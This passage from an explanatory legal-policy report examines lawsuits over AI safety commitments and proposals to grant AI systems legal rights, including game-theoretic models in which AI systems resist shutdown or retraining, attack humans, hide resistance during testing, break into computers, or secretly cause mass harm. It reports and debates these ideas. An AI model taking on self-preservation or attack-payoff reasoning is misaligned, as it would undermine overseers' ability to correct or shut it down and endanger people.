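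The security firm can show a loss but cannot point to such a prohibition. Someone who thinks a voluntary testing agreement is too weak usually has neither. Outsiders also cannot normally enforce the promises Anthropic made to get its models back, since even a formal consent decree generally binds only the parties to it.

Customers may have an indirect route to court if a company advertises a safety commitment and does not keep it. In 2011 California's highest court let people sue a lock manufacturer over a false "Made in U.S.A." label, because they had paid for locks they would not otherwise have bought. A business that chose a model because its developer had published promises about testing could make a similar claim. The business would have to show that it relied on the promise, and a vague commitment would be hard to prove false.

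Requesting government records is the easiest way to gain standing, because a refusal is enough of an injury to sue over. Protect Democracy sued on this basis for the White House's secret testing framework, and Legion's chief executive, Arthur Rothrock, filed a declaration in support. But such a suit can only produce documents, and in this case the government withheld them all.

Agreements between companies are more exposed to lawsuits, because antitrust law prohibits many of them and lets customers sue. On 18 September, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceX's AI division and Google over an alleged pact to slow down AI development. They say the pact makes their subscriptions less valuable (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). The main evidence is that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario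 Amodei, published an essay calling for a coordinated slowdown, and the other companies' leaders publicly endorsed it the same day. It is doubtful that this amounts to an agreement, and the subscribers would also have to show what they lost.

The subscribers do not object to a company slowing down on its own, so a company could satisfy both them and the nonprofits by pausing alone, but it would risk falling behind its competitors. An injunction requiring all five developers to pause would remove much of that risk, and complying with it would not be a conspiracy.

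### Should more people be able to sue?

The best argument for wider private enforcement is that attorneys general have limited budgets and political reasons to leave some companies alone. For similar reasons, Ayres and Braithwaite wanted outside groups to have the same right to sue as the regulator. Private lawsuits can also force a company to hand over internal documents, and they sometimes work when regulators fail. The Illinois privacy law that let individuals sue Clearview led to a ban on most private sales, while European authorities were still trying to collect their fines.

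Adding enforcers would do little to deter violations under SB 53 as it stands. If skipping a set of tests saves a developer $5 million and counts as one violation, a $1 million penalty would not deter the developer even if someone were certain to sue. Private groups would add more by asking judges to order the missing tests than by seeking penalties.

California's history offers an argument against broad standing. Voters narrowed the state's Unfair Competition Law in 2004 after some lawyers had used it to threaten small businesses over trivial violations and collect settlements. Large AI developers can better afford to fight such claims than a car repair shop can, but a start-up might not be able to. Private suits can also seek conflicting outcomes, as they did in 2026, when some claimants wanted access to a powerful model and others wanted to stop anyone from building the next one. A regulator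 can at least try to weigh both interests, whereas a judge hears mainly from the parties to the case.

A more serious objection is that lawsuits penalise companies for being candid about risk. The nonprofits based their complaint largely on executives' statements about the dangers of their own products. Lawyers who read it will probably advise other executives to say less, and a developer that expects every risk assessment it publishes to be used as evidence has a reason to keep them vague. Cooperative schemes depend on companies admitting what worries them. SB 53 limits the damage by requiring large developers to publish their frameworks and by banning false statements about risk, but it cannot make them share their doubts.

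American environmental law offers a compromise. Under the Clean Water Act, a citizen who wants to sue a polluter must usually give 60 days' notice, and cannot proceed if the government is already pursuing the case diligently. A similar rule for AI could let an advocacy group enforce a developer's published safety framework if the attorney general did not act. Making an injunction the only remedy would reduce the financial incentive to bring weak claims. This rule would not suit a customer in Legion's position, because Legion's case was over within 60 days of the order. Such a customer needs a right to an early hearing, and perhaps a rule that lets the judge decide the case even after officials have lifted the order.

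## Legal rights for AI systems as an alternative to force

A few scholars think AI systems should eventually be able to go to court, because governments may one day face systems they cannot reliably control by force. Salib and Goldstein (2026), a law professor and a philosopher, make the fullest case in *AI Rights for Human Safety*. They propose giving sufficiently capable AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue anyone who wrongfully harms them. The purpose is to protect humans, so the argument does not depend on whether AI systems are conscious or can suffer.

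### AI systems as property

Today an AI model belongs to its developer or to whoever has acquired it. The owner may copy, retrain or delete it, and police and courts will protect the owner's right to do so. An AI agent cannot enforce a deal it makes, and its earnings belong to somebody else. In episode 44 of a podcast on AI safety research, Salib told Filan (2025) that if a future OpenAI model had a cryptocurrency wallet, the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, could lawfully take the coins, because by default they would already be his.

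Some American states have passed laws against legal personhood for AI. In 2022 Idaho denied legal personality to AI, along with animals, features of the environment and inanimate objects. North Dakota excluded AI from its legal definition of a person in 2023, and in 2024 Utah barred its public bodies from granting or recognising personhood for AI. These laws would obstruct Salib and Goldstein's proposal, because state law governs contracts, property and most injury claims. Congress could probably override them for business that crosses state lines. The European Parliament suggested the status of "electronic person" for the most advanced robots in 2017, but by 2020 its position was that AI systems have no legal personality.

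A limited liability company might offer a way around these laws. The law professor Shawn Bayern has argued that someone could set one up, write its rules so that it must follow a program's decisions, and then leave it without any human members. Other scholars doubt that courts would accept this. Even if they did, the rights would belong to the company, which a state can dissolve, as Alexander and Simon (2026) point out in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*.

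### Whales, a macaque and a machine

Courts have already had to decide what a non-human needs in order to sue, because lawyers have sued in the names of animals. In *Cetacean Community v. Bush* (2004), a self-appointed lawyer sued in the name of all the world's whales, dolphins and porpoises to restrict the US Navy's use of a powerful sonar. The federal appeals court for the western states held that the Constitution does not stop Congress from letting animals sue, since companies and small children can sue even though someone else has to act for them. But Congress would have to say so plainly, and it had not done so in any of the environmental laws the lawyer relied on.

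In *Naruto v. Slater* (2018), the animal rights group PETA sued a photographer for infringing the copyright of a macaque that had taken pictures of itself with his unattended camera. The same court was bound by the whale ruling and reluctantly accepted that the macaque had constitutional standing, but it dismissed the case because the Copyright Act does not let animals sue. The judges also doubted that PETA could speak for the macaque, since the group had shown no significant relationship with the animal.

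In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), the federal appeals court in Washington ruled that an author must be human under the Copyright Act. Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, had tried to register the copyright in a picture made by his software, listing the software as the author and himself as the owner. Under the Act, copyright normally lasts for the author's life plus 70 years, and some rights pass to a surviving spouse, which makes no sense for a machine. The Supreme Court later declined to hear the case. Thaler wanted the copyright for himself, so the case did not test whether software could sue.

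All three cases depended on what Congress had written, so a legislature could pass a clear statute allowing AI systems to sue. A system would still need to show an injury, and the rights Salib and Goldstein chose would make that easier. Judges would struggle to say what a deleted model has lost, but if a customer refused to pay a system that had a bank account, the loss would be an ordinary debt.

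### Forfeiture, in which the defendant is a thing

An AI system might well appear in court as a defendant before it appears as a claimant. In civil forfeiture, the government sues property that it links to a crime, which is why cases have names like *United States v. Approximately 64,695 Pounds of Shark Fins*. Federal law allows the forfeiture of property used to hack computers, and that property could include an AI model.

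In most federal cases, the agency must notify the people with an interest in the property within 60 days of seizing it. If one of them files a sworn claim, the government has 90 days to go to court or return the property. In court, the government must show that the property was more likely than not connected to the crime, and even then an innocent owner can recover it. The owner of the shark fins, a Hong Kong company, won in 2008 because federal rules had not given it fair warning that the ship carrying them counted as a fishing vessel. The court upheld the company's right to due process, not a right belonging to the fins.

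The hearing can also come late. In *Culley v. Marshall* (2024), two women whose cars the police had seized over other people's alleged drug offences wanted a quick hearing on whether the police could keep the cars until the forfeiture case was decided. The Supreme Court ruled that owners are entitled to a timely forfeiture hearing but not to a separate preliminary one. A start-up could go bankrupt waiting for its hearing if the government had seized its only model.

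With a runaway system, there may be no claimant. Suppose an AI agent hacks a bank from a server that it rented with stolen money, and the developer, fearing liability, denies owning that copy. If nobody files a claim, the government wins by default, and a judge who doubts the evidence hears from nobody who would challenge it. If the agent filed a claim itself, the court would reject it.

### Why each side would attack

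Salib and Goldstein consider AI systems that pursue goals partly in conflict with human goals, can anticipate what people will do, and are what they call moderately powerful. People cannot reliably control a moderately powerful system, but it could not defeat humanity without significant losses. They put current systems below this level.

A company has good reason to shut down such a system. If the system's goals overlap with the company's by 40%, a replacement with an 80% overlap would serve the company much better. But the system cannot pursue any goal once it is switched off, so it has reason to resist. If it resists, the police and perhaps the army will side with the company. A limited attack by either side would provoke a devastating response, so each does best to disable the other permanently.

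Salib and Goldstein treat humans and AI systems as two players in a prisoner's dilemma, like the one between the sulphur polluter and its regulator. An "attack" by humans includes shutdown, retraining or total control. The units are arbitrary, and the AI systems' payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Humans attack | Humans leave AI systems alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AI systems attack** | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
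| **AI systems leave humans alone** | 0 / 5,000 | 3,000 / 3,000 |

If humans attack, the AI systems get 1,000 by fighting back and nothing otherwise. If humans leave them alone, they get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by keeping the peace. Humans face the same choice, so each side does better by attacking whatever the other does. Both attack and get 1,000 each, although they could have had 3,000 each by keeping the peace. Threatening the AI systems with further penalties does not help, because they already expect to lose everything.

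Salib and Goldstein model a right not to be switched off or reprogrammed as a transfer, *t*, from humans to AI systems when humans exploit the systems and they obey. The systems will obey only if *t* is more than 1,000, the payoff they could get by fighting. Humans must keep more than 3,000 of their 5,000, or they would do better to leave the systems alone, and the systems would then attack. Any *t* between 1,000 and 2,000 therefore works. But if exploiting obedient systems is worth 3,999 to humans instead of 5,000, *t* has to be both above 1,000 and below 999, which is impossible. The right is also hard for AI systems to trust, because humans lose whatever the systems gain from it and would always be tempted to take it back.

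### How trade changes the payoffs

Salib and Goldstein rely on ordinary commercial contracts between humans and AI systems. An AI system might design a vaccine in exchange for computing time to use for its own goals, and if either side failed to deliver, the other could sue. A contract in which both sides promised not to attack would be worthless, because a successful attack might leave no court to enforce it.

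In their example, each side gains 3 from an honest trade. Without courts, a side that takes the goods or the money without giving anything back gets 5, so neither side risks trading. Once a court can award damages, cheating brings only 2, and both sides keep the bargain. A gain of 3 is tiny compared with the 5,000 from a successful attack, but trades can continue indefinitely, while an attack ends them. After 1,667 trades each side has 5,001, more than an attack would have brought.

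That number depends on some generous assumptions. Salib and Goldstein ignore discounting, which means valuing a gain next year less than a gain today, and write that including it would generally just mean more trades. This is not always true. If each trade is worth a fraction *d* of the one before, an endless series is worth 3 / (1 − *d*), which exceeds 5,000 only if *d* is above 0.9994. With one trade a day, the total falls short of 5,000 if either side discounts the future by more than about 20% a year. An AI system with a one-in-four chance each year of being replaced by a newer model would exceed that limit. If trades were worth ten times as much, the limit would rise to almost 90% a year, so the result depends heavily on the value of each trade.

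Another assumption is that an attacker ends up with 5,000 in total, no matter when it attacks. A real attacker would probably keep much of what it had already earned, so past trade would not deter it. For trade to prevent an attack, the trades still to come would always have to be worth more than attacking.

Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that even when trade is worth more than an attack, a side that expects to be attacked does better by attacking. If peaceful trade is worth 5,001 to each side, a 0.1% chance that the other will attack is enough to make attacking first the better choice. If trade is worth 10,000, attacking first is better only if that chance exceeds about 83%. Salib and Goldstein therefore want to grant rights early, before AI systems are dangerous and while humans could still dominate them. Humans would be sacrificing that advantage, which would make their promise of rights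 more believable.

Some evidence from human conflicts supports the theory. Salib and Goldstein cite a 1999 review of research on trade and conflict, in which about twice as many studies linked trade to peace as found the opposite. In a randomised experiment, Israelis who received Israeli and Palestinian stocks to trade became more likely to vote for peace. But Britain and Germany went to war in 1914 even though they were major trading partners. People on both sides of a human conflict also usually need the same food, water and air, and AI systems don't need these.

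### Do AI systems have stable goals, and how many of them are there?

Long-term trade only appeals to a system that will keep the same goals. The main goal of the agents that broke into Hugging Face apparently concerned their test scores, so an offer of a decade of steady business would have meant little to them once the test ended.

Developers also keep changing their systems through training. Filan asked what would happen if a system gained rights partway through and refused further training because it might alter its goals. The developer might have to stop there, which would limit how capable its models could become. Salib had not considered this and thought such a limit might be good. The limit would also give companies a strong reason to deny that any of their models had reached the threshold for rights.

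A court must also know who the parties are. If Hugging Face could have sued the AI system responsible for the July break-in, the defendant might have been the two models, the about 700 agents that attacked it, or all 1,200 agents in the test. Salib and Goldstein leave the question open but suggest that copies that share goals and can coordinate amount to a single decision-maker. The July agents coordinated, but about 500 of them apparently took no part in the attack.

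Salib agreed with Filan that it is unclear what should count as one AI. He would choose whatever definition made the legal system work best, and noted that the law once treated a whole household's property as the father's. A register of AI systems, like the one for companies, could assign each a name, assets and an address for legal papers. It would need a rule about copying, or a system in debt could copy itself to another server and start again under a new name.

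Alexander and Simon, who study law and philosophy, are more sceptical about current models. One language model runs as a huge number of short-lived, overlapping copies, each of which can take on different characters. Alexander and Simon do not think such a model is an individual that can keep a promise or answer for what it did last year. A robot with its own long-term memory and no backup would be easier to treat as an individual.

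### Would AI systems gain more from trade than from conflict?

Salib and Goldstein argue that people could still have something to sell to AI systems that are better than them at every job. Their argument relies on comparative advantage, the economic principle that even someone who is better at everything can gain by leaving some work to others. For example, a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour could do her own taxes in half an hour, but that would cost her $500 in lost fees. She does better to pay an accountant $300, even though the accountant takes twice as long.

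In the same way, an AI system devoted to finding prime numbers might pay people to maintain its servers so that it could spend all its computing power on primes. This works only if the system is short of something people do not need much, such as specialised chips. If it is short of energy, keeping people alive uses up energy it could spend on computing, and Salib and Goldstein accept that its best move would then be to take the power supply and let people starve. They suggest that a very capable system might remove the shortage by inventing fusion reactors, which is possible, but relying on it would put human survival at risk.

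Comparative advantage also does not guarantee that people can live on what they earn. The accountant gets $300 because the lawyer has no cheaper alternative. If a robot could do the same work for a few cents' worth of computing power, the accountant could charge no more than that.

### Could AI systems trust human courts?

Legal rights would work as an alternative to force only if AI systems believed that human courts would rule in their favour and that legislatures would not tax away their earnings. Salib and Goldstein answer that foreign companies cannot vote either, yet most governments respect their contracts because confiscation would drive away useful business.

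One of their footnotes gives a counterexample, in which the Portuguese Inquisition confiscated the wealth of merchants of Jewish descent. The king and the nobility could do little to stop it, even though the confiscations badly damaged the country's trade. Governments sometimes act against their economic interests. Anthropic had full legal personality and good lawyers, but the June export-control order still led it to switch off two models without a hearing. An AI system with fewer allies and no vote could reasonably expect worse treatment.

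### Would rights make AI systems too powerful?

Salib and Goldstein argue that letting AI systems own property is less dangerous than it seems, even though the systems could use their wealth to buy computing power, influence and weapons. In their view, weak systems would stay controllable even with some money, and overwhelmingly powerful ones would win a conflict with humans whether or not they could own property. For systems in between, their theory predicts war without rights, so granting rights would at worst postpone it.

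They admit that postponing a war could lead humans to lose one they might have won. They also give an example of how the terms of peace could change. Suppose a war would destroy 20% of the resources in dispute, and each side has an even chance of winning the rest. Each side can expect 40% from fighting, so both prefer a peaceful split that gives each more than 40%. Now suppose the AI systems grow richer and their chance of winning rises to 90%. They can then expect 72% from a war, and humans only 8%. Both sides would still prefer some peaceful deal, but humans could get at most 28%.

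The claim that war is likely without rights is also an assumption. If good monitoring and training could keep a moderately powerful system in check for ten years, giving it property during that time would add to the danger. Barnett (2024) defends AI rights in *Consider granting AIs freedom* but thinks governments should combine them with some controls.

Salib and Goldstein would attach duties to the rights. Systems would not be allowed to buy weapons or political influence, or to improve themselves without human oversight, and they would have to report how they used their computing power. They would have no right to privacy or to make copies of themselves. The rights would make these duties easier to enforce, because a system that owned property would risk losing it. Ayres and Braithwaite's enforcement pyramid needs sanctions between a warning and a shutdown, such as fines, which a system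 without property cannot pay.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who replied to Barnett's post, doubts that AI systems would obey such duties. He argues that a system that could gain by breaking the law would look for a way to do it unnoticed. He imagines a system that could double its wealth by secretly releasing a deadly virus, with a 40% chance of being caught. Even if it would lose everything when caught, it would have a 60% chance of doubling its wealth, so on average it would end up with 1.2 times what it has now. Confiscation would deter it only if the chance of being caught were above 50%.

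Barnett replied that a system with roughly human abilities would usually do better through legal trade than by risking shutdown, and that few systems would have inherently destructive goals. Byrnes thought this relied too heavily on experience with people, who mostly want to fit in with those around them. Legal rights do make crime less attractive, as Barnett argues, but that is not enough if a single undetected crime could kill millions.

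### Would rights prevent a shutdown?

Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, told the Guardian that giving AI systems rights would eventually mean "we're not allowed to shut them down", according to Alexander and Simon's *Thanks to Rights-Balancing, We Don't Need to Choose*. They list the historian Yuval Harari, Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman and the physicist Max Tegmark among others who share this concern.

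The answer to Bengio's objection depends on which rights an AI system has. *Against Coercion* (2026) proposes that AI systems should own their weights and the computing power they need to exist, and that nobody should be able to take these away. That would make the objection hard to answer, because a data centre could not switch off a dangerous system without taking its property. Salib and Goldstein propose no general right to stay switched on, although a right to sue over deliberate destruction comes close to one. Salib told Filan that shutdown would remain available as the most severe penalty.

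Alexander and Simon distinguish between suspending a system and deleting it. They think people could lawfully switch off even a system with a fundamental right to go on existing, because engineers can store its weights and current state and restart it later. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) likewise suggests that taking a system offline temporarily may do it no lasting harm. Alexander and Simon compare suspension with quarantine, which restricts people's freedom to protect others. They do not think current language models qualify for such rights, and they take no position on whether anyone should build systems that would.

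Their procedure for a system that has not yet hurt anyone would work roughly as follows:

1. A monitoring AI without rights of its own detects signs of danger and suspends the system immediately.
2. A representative whom the system chose in advance argues its case while it is switched off.
3. A board of humans and AI systems decides whether to restart it, and the representative can appeal.
4. If the system stays off, the board reviews the case regularly, and the government has to justify each extension.

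If a system had already caused serious harm, a trial would follow, and only then could a court order deletion.

This fits the three factors from *Mathews v. Eldridge* fairly well. A reversible suspension takes less from the system than deletion would, so it is easier to justify before a hearing. The risk of error is high when the evidence is a prediction, which makes a prompt review worthwhile. But some details need work. Suspension could harm a system that owns property, because its contracts could lapse and its investments could fail while it was off. Putting AI systems on the board is also risky if they might side with one another, as the July agents did.

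A government could adopt the most useful parts of this approach without recognising any AI rights. Storing a copy instead of deleting it costs little, and the AI Kill Switch Act would already require companies to preserve the weights. According to Alexander and Simon, Anthropic has promised to keep the weights of every model it has publicly released for as long as the company exists. A legislature could also let judges appoint a lawyer to argue against deletion when no owner comes forward. The lawyer could argue that the government might have the wrong system or that the evidence was weak, without claiming that the system had been wronged.

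### Putting human control first

Many people in the field want AI systems that accept human control, which would make bargaining with them unnecessary. In September 2026, Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its own models that ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, according to THE Journal. Under the draft, the models must accept shutdown and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training and planned to revise it, then use it to guide development from 2027.

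Byrnes offers a good argument for this approach. If developers can train AI systems to respect the law even when they would benefit from breaking it, they can presumably also train them not to want property. Otherwise, rights are a weak defence against systems that will break any rule when it benefits them. It is also easier to relax control later than to withdraw rights. Salib and Goldstein concede that once AI systems own businesses and employ people, it could be very difficult to take their rights away, though they expect people would do it after a serious attack.

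Developers cannot yet be sure the training has worked, which is the weakness of the control approach. A model that accepts shutdown in every test may have learned to value human control, or it may have learned that resisting during a test leads to retraining. Salib told Filan that testing creates an incentive to hide resistance whenever failure means being switched off or retrained. The incidents of summer 2026 do not settle the question, because the agents broke into computers to complete a task, not to avoid being switched off.

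Rights and control also need not apply to the same systems. A company could train its models to Microsoft's standard, and a legislature could separately decide what to offer a system that had escaped and could not be recaptured. But rewarding only escaped systems would give others a reason to escape. Salib and Goldstein would avoid this problem by granting rights to capable systems before any escaped, so the rights would go to systems that their owners could still switch off.
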